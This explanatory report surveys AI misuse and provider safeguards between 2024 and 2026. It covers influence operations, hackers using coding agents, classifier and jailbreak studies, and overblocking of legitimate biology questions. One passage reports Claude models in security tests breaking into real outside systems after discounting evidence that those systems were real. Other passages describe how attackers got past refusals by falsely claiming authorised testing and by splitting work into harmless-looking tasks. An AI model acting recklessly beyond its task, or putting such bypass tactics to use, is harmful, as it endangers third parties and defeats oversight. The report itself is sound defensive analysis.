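The jailbreak result showed that the same model could refuse or go along with the same harmful task depending on the text around it. Different prompts could therefore explain why ChaosGPT's helper behaved differently from its other model, even if both were GPT-3.5.

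A year later, Anthropic reported higher refusal rates in Claude Opus 4.5's system card, which describes the model's tests and risks. The model refused all 150 requests in a test of malicious coding. But in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, it refused about 78% of malicious requests, such as writing malware or software for spying on people without their consent. When it could operate a computer, it refused about 88% of harmful tasks, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4.1.

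These tests used different requests, so the figures don't show that the same request is more likely to succeed in a coding agent. The figures also come from the company that made the model and date from November 2025. A refusal rate of 88% still means the model doesn't refuse about one in eight harmful tasks on the first attempt, and a user can rephrase a refused request and try again. The rates also leave out the filters that providers run outside the model.

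Tests like these mostly measure how models respond when a request is plainly harmful. ChaosGPT's goals were plainly harmful, but its steps were a search, some notes and a few tweets, and a model that saw only those steps would have had little reason to refuse. Criminals and state-backed hackers have since exploited this weakness by hiding the purpose of what they ask agents to do.

In 2026, the most striking cases of agents causing trouble involved no destructive goal. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake left them connected to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt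 at concealment, but judged that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests. Training a model to refuse requests like those of ChaosGPT's user would not have prevented these break-ins, because the testers had given the models a legitimate task.

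## How did misuse change as models became more capable?

In 2024, the people providers caught misusing models mostly used them to write, translate and get help with small pieces of code. By the second half of 2025, some hackers were using a coding agent to do most of the work of breaking into organisations and stealing their data. Influence operations changed less. In 2026 their operators still used ChatGPT largely as an office assistant, and most of their campaigns reached few people, although one Russian operation reached many more. Nearly all of this evidence comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which decide what to publish, so it is good evidence of how some people have misused the models but much weaker evidence of how many do.

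### Text first, then code

OpenAI published an early report on misuse of its models, *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations*, in May 2024. OpenAI had closed accounts belonging to operations from Russia, China, Iran and Israel. Stoic, the Israeli company behind one of them, had used OpenAI's models to write and edit articles and comments, and to invent people and biographies for fake accounts.

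None of the operations relied on AI alone. Ben Nimmo, who investigated them for OpenAI, said they mixed human and machine writing, according to KQED, a public broadcaster in California. The models helped them write more and translate better, but did not solve what Nimmo considered their main problem, distribution. OpenAI concluded that its services had not significantly increased the operations' audiences. The Record, a security news site, noted that Meta had recently reached a similar conclusion about covert campaigns on its own platforms.

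By October 2024, OpenAI had disrupted more than 20 operations that year that used its models for tasks ranging from improving malicious software to rewriting phishing emails and tweets, according to The Record's *OpenAI disrupts 20 campaigns to misuse its tech*. CyberScoop reported that CyberAv3ngers, an Iranian group that had attacked American water facilities the year before, asked ChatGPT about common default passwords and got help with scripts. Manufacturers often print default passwords in their manuals, so the answer probably saved the group little more than some searching.

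The range of cases then widened. OpenAI's June 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, covers ten cases, including deceptive job applications, comment spam apparently from the Philippines and a probable scam from Cambodia. But in October 2025 OpenAI still found that offenders were mostly adding AI to their existing methods, CyberScoop reported.

By 2025, some malicious users were using several companies' models. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) describes a Russian influence operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts, apparently for another company's video generator. A group of Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT to plan phishing software that they wanted to run on DeepSeek. In such cases OpenAI could see the planning but not the result, so it may have underestimated how much AI contributed.

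### How OpenAI measures reach

OpenAI rates influence operations on a six-step scale that Nimmo devised before joining the company. In *The Breakout Scale*, Nimmo (2020) designed it to rely only on what investigators can observe. They can see where an operation's messages turned up, but they can rarely find out what it was trying to achieve or whether it changed anyone's mind.

| Category | How far the operation spread | Operations that OpenAI put there |
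|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | Two Chinese campaigns, June 2026 |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one | The highest rating in the May 2024 report |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | A fake Russian-run institute, August 2026 (lower end) |
| Four | Mainstream media repeat its messages | Fake Iranian journalists, October 2026 |
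| Five | Politicians, celebrities or other prominent people amplify it | A Russian operation in Latin America, October 2026 |
| Six | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence | None of these |

The scale suits campaigns that seek a large audience. The 2026 paper *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* points out that the scale works less well for operations that do not need wide exposure. For example, an operation that drives one dissident off social media may have fully achieved its aim and still be in Category One.

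### Influence operations in 2026

OpenAI described five influence operations in its reports of June, August and October 2026. All five used ChatGPT, the chat product. OpenAI does not allow access from Russia or China, so the operators there connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location.

The two Chinese campaigns described in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) come closest to what researchers had feared from GPT-3. In one, users posing as Americans had ChatGPT write short comments and make images that blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. These users probably worked at a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. In the other, users asked for large batches of comments and for cartoons criticising American tariffs, and wanted the cartoons to show Donald Trump but not Xi Jinping.

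Both groups also used ChatGPT for routine work such as editing reports. The data-centre group had it format worksheets and write code to automate logging in to social media accounts. One report was about how to run Facebook accounts without the company noticing that they were connected. ChatGPT refused when the group asked for personal attacks on Li Ying, a well-known Chinese dissident.

Most of the posts got little or no response. OpenAI has a stake in this subject, because it depends on data centres and believes that a related network spread false claims about leaks of ChatGPT users' data. That is a reason to be careful with its view that the campaigns were significant, but its finding that hardly anyone saw them is easier to trust, since a larger audience would have supported that view.

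In August OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel that published a "sovereignty index" favourable to Russia. According to OpenAI, users in Russia had ChatGPT write posts promoting the institute and told it to remove any linguistic clues that they were Russian. ChatGPT did not write the articles on the institute's website. OpenAI checked 36 of these and found that 34 were copies of other people's work, including one on migration that the site credited to an Australian professor of food science.

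The institute's posts usually got few views, though related Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. The operation used ChatGPT for a small part of its work, but investigating the AI-generated posts led OpenAI to the rest of the operation.

In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described the most successful case. A Russian group had secretly controlled the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a research platform on relations between India and Latin America. Under the invented name Mia Clark, the group hired, paid and directed researchers in Latin America, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. The center published more than 60 articles, many with original research, according to *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026).

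The group mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior. In most cases, OpenAI did not see the group using it to produce material for the campaigns themselves (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations*, 2026). In some cases, though, ChatGPT helped make fake leaked documents and wrote scripts for audio recordings (Antoniuk, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, 2026).

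Some of the operation's claims spread widely. During protests in Bolivia in May 2026, the group released a fake recording in which an employee of the state water company said the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government had to deny it. In Peru, the group posed as education officials and emailed schools, telling them to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whom Russian propaganda uses to portray Ukraine as a Nazi state. The group then claimed to have placed stories about the events in Peruvian and Polish media. OpenAI confirmed that the articles had appeared and that a Polish member of the European Parliament had responded to one.

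OpenAI rated the operation Category Five, the first time it had reported disrupting one at that level. Few of the operations it tracks rank above Category One or Two (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*).

The rating applies to the whole operation, so it does not measure how much ChatGPT contributed. People invented the research center, hired its staff and tricked the schools, and they could have done all this in 2015, before ChatGPT existed. A fact-check or an official denial shows only that a claim spread, not that many people believed it. OpenAI had to be careful with the group's reports, because in some of them the group exaggerated its successes or took credit for things that had happened without it.

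The Iranian operation used ChatGPT for more of its public content. Its operators had the model improve long articles about the war between the United States and Iran, and write pitches to editors under the names of seven invented journalists. OpenAI found almost 100 of these articles in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets, one of which had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. Readers seldom commented on or shared the articles. The operators also had ChatGPT write batches of social media comments, which got few likes or replies. OpenAI rated the operation Four because real publications had accepted the articles.

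OpenAI concluded that the two October operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", and that AI made some of the work easier. Both spread their messages through institutions that people already trusted, such as schools and news sites, which got them round the distribution problem Nimmo had described in 2024.

Internal reports are useful to investigators because people tell their bosses things they wouldn't post publicly. The Russian reports discussed wages, hiring and firing, which helped OpenAI work out who was in charge. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a similar, earlier case from February 2026, in which ChatGPT refused to help a person linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese prime minister. But the same person also asked ChatGPT to edit status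 reports, and OpenAI learned from them about a much larger effort to suppress dissent.

This also makes it hard to say how common AI-written propaganda is. The February reports described a strategy of running Chinese open-weight models on local computers. If the operators followed it, OpenAI would have seen the paperwork but not the posts, which another model would have written.

Outside researchers have mostly agreed that AI-assisted campaigns have low reach. Graphika, a company that studies online networks, found in *Cheap Tricks* that some of these campaigns rely on mass-produced, low-quality posts and get minimal engagement. Bengio and colleagues published a similar finding before the October cases.

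### Coding agents as hackers

The change in hacking was much larger. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used the coding agent Claude Code to steal data and demand money for keeping it private. The operation may have affected at least 17 organisations within about a month, including hospitals, emergency services and government bodies. The ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000.

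Two years earlier, a criminal would have had to copy a model's suggestions into other programs and tell the model what happened. Claude Code could run the programs and read the results itself. The criminal gave it a file of standing instructions, which falsely claimed that the work was authorised security testing for companies with support contracts. Security testers break into their clients' systems with permission, so many of the individual steps would have looked the same in a legitimate test.

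In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had stopped an espionage campaign, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations and got into a few of them. Its members claimed to work for a security firm and divided the operation into tasks that looked harmless separately. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. Claude also made mistakes that slowed the attackers down, such as reporting login details that did not work, so people had to check its results.

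*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) later compared this campaign with others that Anthropic had stopped. The attackers had used 30 different hacking techniques, about as many as dozens of less dangerous users. The group stood out because it had built software around Claude that connected these techniques, so the agent could go from one stage of a break-in to the next without waiting for a person.

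Less than a year later, Anthropic found this way of working among every kind of hacker it investigated. Its September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. One case involved a Russian espionage group that targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and was particularly interested in military drones. Anthropic considers its evidence consistent with reports linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking team associated with Russian intelligence.

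The group's agents watched for signs that security products had detected its malware. When they found any, they rewrote the malware until the products no longer detected it. Defenders used to gain time by learning to recognise an attacker's tools, because a person then had to build new ones. That advantage shrinks if agents can rebuild the tools faster than defenders can update their products, though Anthropic qualifies this with "at least in theory".

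| Operation | What people decided | What they left to Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Data extortion, August 2025 | The aim of making money, and which methods they preferred | How to get into each network, what to steal, how much to demand and how to word the threat |
| Espionage attributed to China, November 2025 | Which organisations to target, when to move from looking to breaking in, whether to use stolen logins, and what data to take in the end | Exploring networks, finding weaknesses, carrying out the break-ins and sorting the stolen data |
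| Russian espionage, September 2026 | Which organisations to target, what to do with the stolen data, and when to change the agents' instructions | Setting up and sending phishing emails, watching for victims, rebuilding malicious software, and extracting and organising data |

The extortionist, in the earliest of these cases, delegated more judgement than either group of spies, probably because their goals differed. A criminal can take money from any hospital or church that will pay, so an odd choice by the agent matters little. A spy who breaks into the wrong ministry may cause a diplomatic crisis or expose the whole operation. How much people delegate therefore depends on how serious a mistake would be as well as on what the model can do.

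### The 832 banned accounts

These cases were exceptional. Anthropic says the ones in its September report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. A June 2026 study by Guru and colleagues at Anthropic covers a broader set of cases, 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026.

The researchers chose the 832 accounts from those that automated safeguards and human investigators had identified, keeping only the ones with enough detail to show which techniques the user had asked Claude for. The accounts were therefore neither a random sample nor all those Anthropic had banned for hacking. A user banned after two suspicious questions would probably have left too little to analyse.

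The researchers gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 that combines the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed to the intended harm, and the actual or possible impact. Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply such factors, so a zero for any one of them makes the whole score zero. Guru and colleagues add them instead. If someone builds working malware with Claude and there is no known victim, multiplication would give a score of zero, but addition still gives a score high enough to attract attention. The drawback is that the score measures how worrying a case is rather than how likely an attack is to succeed.

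The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from about 33% in the first six months to about 56% in the second. The researchers take this as a sign that AI is helping attackers carry out more advanced operations with less effort.

Better detection could produce the same rise, as they partly acknowledge. Suppose that 100 serious and 100 minor offenders use Claude in each half-year. If Anthropic catches 30 of the serious ones and 60 of the minor ones, a third of its bans are for serious misuse. If better detection then lets it catch 76 of the serious ones and still 60 of the minor ones, the proportion rises to 56%, although the offenders have not changed. Anthropic was building new ways to detect serious hacking during this period, including a classifier for cases like the extortion campaign.

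The researchers' main argument for a real change is that users asked for different things. Requests for help with phishing fell by 8.6% between the two halves, while requests connected with exploring accounts in a network, which hackers normally do after breaking in, rose by 8.9%. This is only weak support for a real shift, because the changes are fairly small and an investigator who gets better at spotting people inside networks will also find more of these requests. The extortion and espionage cases are stronger evidence, because they show people doing things with Claude in late 2025 that no provider had reported in 2024.

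Most of the 832 users were still preparing attacks rather than carrying them out. About two-thirds used Claude to develop malicious software, while only 54 of the 832 (6.5%) used it to move between computers inside a victim's network. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. A user's technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of the score.

Some 80% of the users had misused Claude Code. But risk scores did not differ significantly between users who worked only in the chat window, only through the API or only with coding agents. What users asked for mattered more than which product they used, so the 80% figure doesn't mean that the coding agent is more dangerous than Anthropic's other products.

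The way the researchers chose accounts may partly explain both findings. A coding agent leaves a long record of commands and files, so its users' accounts are more likely to have enough detail to be included, which would push up the 80%. A chat user may have had to do something unusually serious to leave as much evidence. If so, the chat users in the study would look riskier than chat users in general, which could hide a real difference between the products. We also can't estimate from the study how likely a user of each product is to misuse it without knowing how many people use each one.

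### Misuse that nobody reports

Anthropic finds cases through its own detection tools and enforcement staff, tips from partners, and public sources, according to its *Threat Intelligence* page. Like OpenAI's "hundreds" in 2022, its figures leave out the people it didn't catch, who may include the most careful and capable offenders.

When there are more cases of misuse than investigators can review, the number a company publishes also depends partly on how many investigators it has hired. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that could not keep up with the disturbing content in millions of ChatGPT messages.

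A company can also miss misuse because the account appears to belong to somebody else. Several of the hackers in Anthropic's September report used API keys stolen from its customers. Nobody has a central record of what people do with open-weight models on their own computers.

Outsiders occasionally find evidence of misuse independently. In July 2026, researchers at INPACT, a group that tracks Russian mercenaries, found invoices showing that a Russian influence network called Politology had paid for ChatGPT and Claude, but not what it had used them for. OpenAI later noticed similarities between Politology and the group behind the Social Research Center, which had repeatedly asked ChatGPT about Politology, but could not establish that they were the same.

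### How much did the models help?

The number of misuse cases doesn't show how much harm the models added. Anthropic tries to judge this uplift by how much AI increased the speed, scale and depth of an operation. In one of its cases, criminals went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Some criminals were very fast before they had AI, so to know how much of that speed came from Claude, we would need to know how long the same people would have taken without it.

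The best evidence concerns people who clearly lacked the skills for what they were doing. In its August 2025 report, Anthropic described North Koreans who used false identities to get remote jobs at technology companies and earn money for the regime. Such schemes used to depend on workers with extensive training. These workers held engineering jobs although they appeared unable to write code or communicate professionally without Claude, and it is hard to see how they could have done that with a search engine.

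Anthropic goes further in its 2026 report, arguing that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. Some of its cases support this, such as that of a lone French-speaking activist who broke into a platform for managing political campaigns and took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions. Other cases fit less well. Two members of a Chinese group that searched for unknown software flaws were undergraduates, but they were studying computing, and one had worked at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive hacking. The Russian spies were probably already skilled, so Claude may have saved them labour more than it taught them anything new.

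Saving labour still matters, because Brundage and colleagues expected it to make attacks more common. The Chinese case Anthropic reported fits this, since the group had agents searching for flaws and collecting documents while its members were away. A team whose agents work around the clock can try many more targets, even if its members are no more skilled than before.

Anthropic is judging the effects of its own product, and it has incentives both to overstate and to understate them. A large uplift makes Claude look powerful and Anthropic's investigators look alert, but it also means that the company's service helped cause the harm. OpenAI has tended to stress how little its models added to influence operations. The difference between the two companies' findings may be real, because skilled labour is scarce in hacking, whereas writing posts was never the hard part of propaganda. But nobody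 outside the companies can check their findings against the original conversations.

In January 2025, Google's threat researchers found that state-backed groups were using Gemini models to work faster, but saw no sign of new capabilities. By that November, they had found malicious programs that queried a language model while running, though some were still experimental. A third provider had thus seen a similar change at about the same time, so the trend is less likely to be just a result of how Anthropic looks for misuse. Bengio and colleagues also concluded that criminals and state-linked groups were using AI in attacks, but left open whether attackers or defenders would benefit more.

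Security companies can confirm some of the attacks using evidence from the victims. In July 2026, Microsoft published a report on a method that the Russian espionage group had used against hotel guests, two months before Anthropic described the same activity. Microsoft's report is good evidence that the attacks happened, but Microsoft could study what reached the victims' devices, while Anthropic could see what the attackers had asked Claude to do. A reliable estimate of uplift would need both kinds of record for the same attacks, and a comparison with similar attacks by people who did not use AI.

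## Which safeguards do providers use, and how well do they work?

Providers check who opens an account, train their models to refuse harmful requests, run classifiers on requests and answers, and look for suspicious patterns in account activity over time. Classifiers have the best published results. In one of Anthropic's tests, adding them raised the share of blocked attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden answers from 14% to more than 95%. The best safeguards make serious misuse slow and expensive, but not impossible. They also block some legitimate requests, and looking for patterns only works if someone keeps a record of what customers write.

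### Identity checks

After OpenAI stopped reviewing applications in 2022, it knew much less about what its API customers were building. In April 2025 it introduced a different check, which would require organisations to submit a government-issued ID to use some of its most advanced models, as Singh reported in *OpenAI introduces ID verification process for access to upcoming AI models*. Organisations that pass may still need separate approval from OpenAI for a particular model.

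Anthropic introduced similar checks for its chat product in April 2026, when it began asking some consumer users for a government ID and a live selfie, according to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*. Its stated reasons, quoted by TechRadar, are preventing abuse, enforcing its policies and complying with the law. ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* notes that Anthropic has not said what percentage of users will have to verify their identity.

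An ID check makes it harder for a banned user to return under a new email address. But it verifies only the account holder, who may not be the person sending the requests. In one case from Anthropic's September 2026 report, criminals used a stolen API key for about three weeks, and the key's real owner could have passed any identity check. End users of other companies' products are not checked either, so OpenAI learns nothing about the hotelier when the firm with the writing assistant verifies its account.

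Identity checks burden people who lack the right documents or don't want to hand them over. Anthropic rejects digital IDs, photocopies and temporary paper IDs. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, a developer had failed the check, apparently because the software misread the language of a document. OpenAI's support staff replied that they couldn't allow a second attempt, though the developer could keep using existing models. Anthropic leaves the IDs and selfies with Persona, an outside company, which also creates a template of the user's face. If that data leaks, users can't change their faces as they would a password.

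### Refusal training

Refusal training changes the model's weights, so it adds no extra step when a request arrives. It works fairly well on plain requests, and the tests of agents showed that recent models refuse most openly harmful tasks. It works much less well against people who try to get around it. The 14% in Anthropic's test measures refusal training alone, and it is so low because every request was a deliberate attempt to trick the model.

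Google's researchers also found, in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), that training methods were not yet robust enough to prevent all misuse. They noted that companies now routinely add separate classifiers to their leading models.

More capable models are not necessarily better at resisting attacks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, compared models' scores on a hard science test with how often attacks on them succeeded. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the differences in resistance. AISI thought the strength of safeguards depended mostly on how much work a company had put into them.

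A model also cannot check why a user wants something, as with the extortionist who posed as an authorised security tester. Accepting such claims lets criminals get help by lying, but ignoring them means refusing to help real testers, whose job is to find weaknesses before criminals do.

### Classifiers on requests and answers

A classifier is separate from the model, so someone who tricks the model still has to get past the classifier. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe in *Constitutional Classifiers* how they built Anthropic's. They first wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of what to allow and block. For chemical weapons, it allowed explanations of school chemistry and blocked help with buying or purifying restricted chemicals. They then had a language model write many examples of allowed and blocked content, which they varied by translating and rewording them. They trained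 one classifier to check requests and another to check answers as the model writes them. The second can stop an answer partway through.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype safeguard and offered them up to $15,000. They were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer nearly all forbidden questions on a subject. The test used ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The participants spent more than 3,000 hours on it, by Anthropic's estimate, and extracted some harmful information, but nobody got answers as detailed as an unguarded model's to more than six of the ten questions.

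The prototype refused too many harmless requests for everyday use, so the researchers trained a less strict version. In automated tests, this version refused more than 95% of attacks it had not seen in training. It increased refusals on Anthropic's chat website by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. The most impressive results therefore come from different systems, since people spent 3,000 hours attacking the strict prototype rather than the version with these modest increases.

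A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reported a two-stage design that needs much less computation. In the first stage, a probe checks every exchange by running a simple calculation on the numbers the model produces internally as it writes. Since the model already produces these numbers, the probe adds almost no computation. The researchers estimate that a probe on a mid-sized model needs about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with about 8 billion for even a small separate classifier.

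If the probe flags an exchange as suspicious, a separate classifier also checks it, and the system combines their two scores. The probe flagged about 5.5% of real traffic. Frequent false alarms from the probe are acceptable because they lead only to a second check.

The researchers compared four designs. They counted a weakness as serious if a single attack got reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

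| Design | Added computing cost (oldest design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier for requests, another for answers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 test queries | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads request and answer together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, with a small and a larger classifier | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe and a classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

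The cost saving is clear, but testers found too few weaknesses to rank the newer designs. They found one weakness in 198,000 queries to the last design, and would have expected about two if it were as strong as the second. The improvement over the oldest design is more convincing, since the three newer designs together had 8 weaknesses in about 993,000 queries, less than half the oldest design's rate.

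Anthropic measured the 0.05% refusal rate by running the final design on a month of real traffic without letting it block anything. The rate includes requests that deserved a refusal, so the system would have wrongly refused at most one request in 2,000. The number of harmful requests it would have missed is unknown, and finding out would require checking a large sample of the requests it would have allowed.

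These classifiers also cover only a few subjects. Anthropic trained the ones in both papers to block help with weapons of mass destruction, so they would not block a request for two hundred fake hotel reviews. AISI found safeguards much easier to bypass on subjects other than biology, and some models answered certain harmful requests when asked directly.

*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes a filter that judges one message at a time. Its developers have validated it only in Russian and English and have not tested it on agents that work through many steps. Whoever runs such a filter also has to decide what happens when it fails. Letting requests through unchecked allows attackers to exploit the outage, but stopping them cuts off every customer.

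### How much effort it takes to get past them

Determined testers still get past safeguards, and by December 2025 AISI had done so with every system it had tested. But the effort required varies widely. On two leading systems released six months apart, AISI's experts needed 10 minutes to get past the earlier one's safeguards against biological misuse and more than seven hours to get past the later one's. They expected a novice to need far longer. AISI credited progress like this to extra layers of protection, including Anthropic's classifiers, though biology is better defended than most subjects.

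In July 2026 FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, compared four leading models by how much it would cost to find a universal jailbreak with FAR.AI's automated tools. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that finding one cost less than $300 for each of two models. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. These amounts assume an attacker with little expertise, so a skilled one might pay less. FAR.AI says that defences already in use elsewhere would fix every weakness it found, which supports AISI's view that the differences between models come from how much companies invest.

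Anthropic does not expect to stop every universal jailbreak. When it launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it said it aimed to make any that remained so slow and costly that it could catch people before they used them on a large scale. This can work even if a classifier misses some attempts, as long as the provider notices the ones that fail.

### People blocked by mistake

Fable 5's classifiers cover much more than the earlier ones. At launch they covered hacking, most of biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. When they detect such a request, a weaker model answers it and the user gets a notice. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and it is less frustrating than a refusal.

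That figure measures something different from the 0.05% for the earlier system, so the gap between them doesn't show that the newer system is far worse. If a classifier flags 0.05% of requests at random, about 5% of sessions with 100 requests will contain at least one flag. Both figures are also averages over all users, and a biologist might trigger a classifier many times a day even if someone planning a holiday never does.

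Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. Because the same research can lead to a vaccine or a weapon, Anthropic added a safety margin, knowingly blocking requests that were very probably harmless but close to ones it wanted to stop. It says that without such broad blocking, it would have had to delay the launch by weeks or months.

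Independent tests showed the effect. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 scored 93% on a set of graduate-level science questions, but 56% when the testers counted refusals as wrong answers. None of these exam questions was written to get help with a weapon.

In August Anthropic rewrote the rules with advice from experts and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology questions went to the weaker model about 85% less often. People could again get answers about lab results and symptoms, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model. Drug developers therefore couldn't use Fable 5 for much of their work, except through programmes that lift some filters for vetted professionals. The next version, Fable 5.1, was better at hacking, so Anthropic gave it a wider safety margin there, but still expected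 fewer mistakes than Fable 5 had made at launch.

These measures at least told users what had happened, but another of Fable 5's safeguards, which limited help with developing advanced AI models, originally did not. Fortune (2026) reported that after complaints, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff", made the safeguard visible and warned that users might see more false alarms as it adjusted its classifiers. Hiding a safeguard makes it harder for attackers to learn how it works. But honest users who get a worse answer may then blame the model or trust the answer, and they can't report a false alarm they don't know about.

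### Limits on customised models

Some providers let customers fine-tune a model on their own examples through the API. Further training can remove refusals, so a customer could use fine-tuning to weaken the model's safeguards. Customers can also include unsafe examples by accident, as Latitude did when it fine-tuned GPT-3 for AI Dungeon. AISI warns that fine-tuning access and API versions that leave out some of the usual filters may create weaknesses that are hard to fix.

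A provider can withhold fine-tuning for its strongest models, screen the training examples, or monitor how a customer uses the fine-tuned model. Because the provider still hosts that model, it can also run classifiers on its inputs and outputs. Screening can miss harmful training data because examples that look harmless separately may have a harmful effect together.

These safeguards are hardest on customers with confidential data. A hospital might want to fine-tune a model on its patient letters without leaving a copy with anyone else. But OpenAI's zero-retention agreements, under which it normally keeps no copy of a customer's text, don't cover fine-tuning. OpenAI stores fine-tuning data until the customer deletes it.

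### From one flag to a whole account

Harmful requests are rare, so even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms. In an example with invented numbers, a provider receives 10 million requests a day, of which 1,000, or 1 in 10,000, are harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests, or 950, and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, or about 10,000. Only about 9% of the flags are correct, so if the provider banned a user for every flag, most of the bans would be mistakes.

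Engineers who build intrusion detection systems have long known about this base-rate problem. *SITO* (2026), a study of a commercial classifier for platforms with young users, points out that a low error rate in a balanced test can hide it. The seller had not measured how often the classifier flagged harmless text, so a platform can't tell whether most of the warnings its moderators see will be wrong.

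One remedy is to wait until an account has several flags before investigating it. Suppose the 10 million requests come from 100,000 accounts with 100 requests each, and the threshold is three flags. An innocent account would average 0.1 flags a day. If the classifier's errors are independent, meaning that one mistake doesn't make another more likely, the chance of three or more is about 1.5 in 10,000, so only about 15 innocent accounts would reach the threshold.

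Suppose also that the 1,000 harmful requests come from 100 accounts that send ten each. Nearly all of these accounts would reach three flags, so about 87% of the accounts under investigation would have sent harmful requests. The rule would miss anyone who sent only one or two harmful requests, and anyone who spread them over several accounts.

However, errors often aren't independent. A toxicology lecturer often asks about poisons, and a classifier that wrongly flags one of these questions will probably flag the next. Suppose that half the false alarms fall on 1% of the accounts, whose owners work on such subjects. The classifier then wrongly flags about 5% of their requests and very few of anyone else's, which changes the result even though the overall error rate is still 0.1%.

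| | Errors spread evenly | Half the errors on 1% of accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent accounts with three flags | About 15 | About 880 |
| Guilty accounts with three flags | About 100 | About 100 |
| Share of these accounts that are guilty | 87% | 10% |

In the second case, requiring three flags is hardly more accurate than requiring one, and nearly everyone wrongly accused works on the same few subjects.

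Classifiers make mistakes in clusters. *Parallax* (2026) tested safeguards for agents on 50 legitimate actions. At the strictest settings, the system blocked 18 of them. A classifier caused 14 of those errors, all on four kinds of action, such as saving a file or sending an email. Its developers had trained it on suspicious text rather than on agents' actions, so it misclassified whole categories of action, each time with complete confidence. Fable 5's problem with biology was similar, but deliberate.

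Missed requests also cluster, because someone who finds a wording that a classifier doesn't recognise can use it again. The 95% may therefore not hold for that person. Combining safeguards that make different mistakes helps. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe and their separate classifier disagreed more often than two separate classifiers did, and this is partly why the pair worked so well together.

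Flags are therefore more useful for deciding which accounts to investigate than which to ban. An investigator can see what else an account has been used for, which may be writing exam questions if it belongs to the toxicology lecturer, or finding a list of victims if it belongs to a criminal. Gizmodo quotes OpenAI as saying it focuses on "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions".

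Investigators can't read millions of conversations, so Anthropic (2025) uses tools that summarise them and group similar ones together. It describes this work as a safety net for harm that its standard detection misses. But the tools detect misuse late, because a pattern appears only after the model has answered some of the requests.

### Bans and warnings to others

A provider can respond to a flag without banning the user. When Anthropic's classifiers flag a request as a possible attempt to get spam or malicious software, the company can add instructions that steer Claude towards a safer answer, or stop the answer. If it sees repeated violations, it may act against the account. This order makes sense because many flags are wrong, and one poor answer harms a wrongly flagged user less than losing the service would.

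Even a careful investigation may not reveal what a user intended. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had cut off researchers over concerns about possible bioweapons work, although it didn't know whether they were trying to make a weapon. According to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, they had evaded its location restrictions and disguised the purpose of their work. Hiding a location is a sign of bad faith, but people in unsupported countries may also do it just to use the product.

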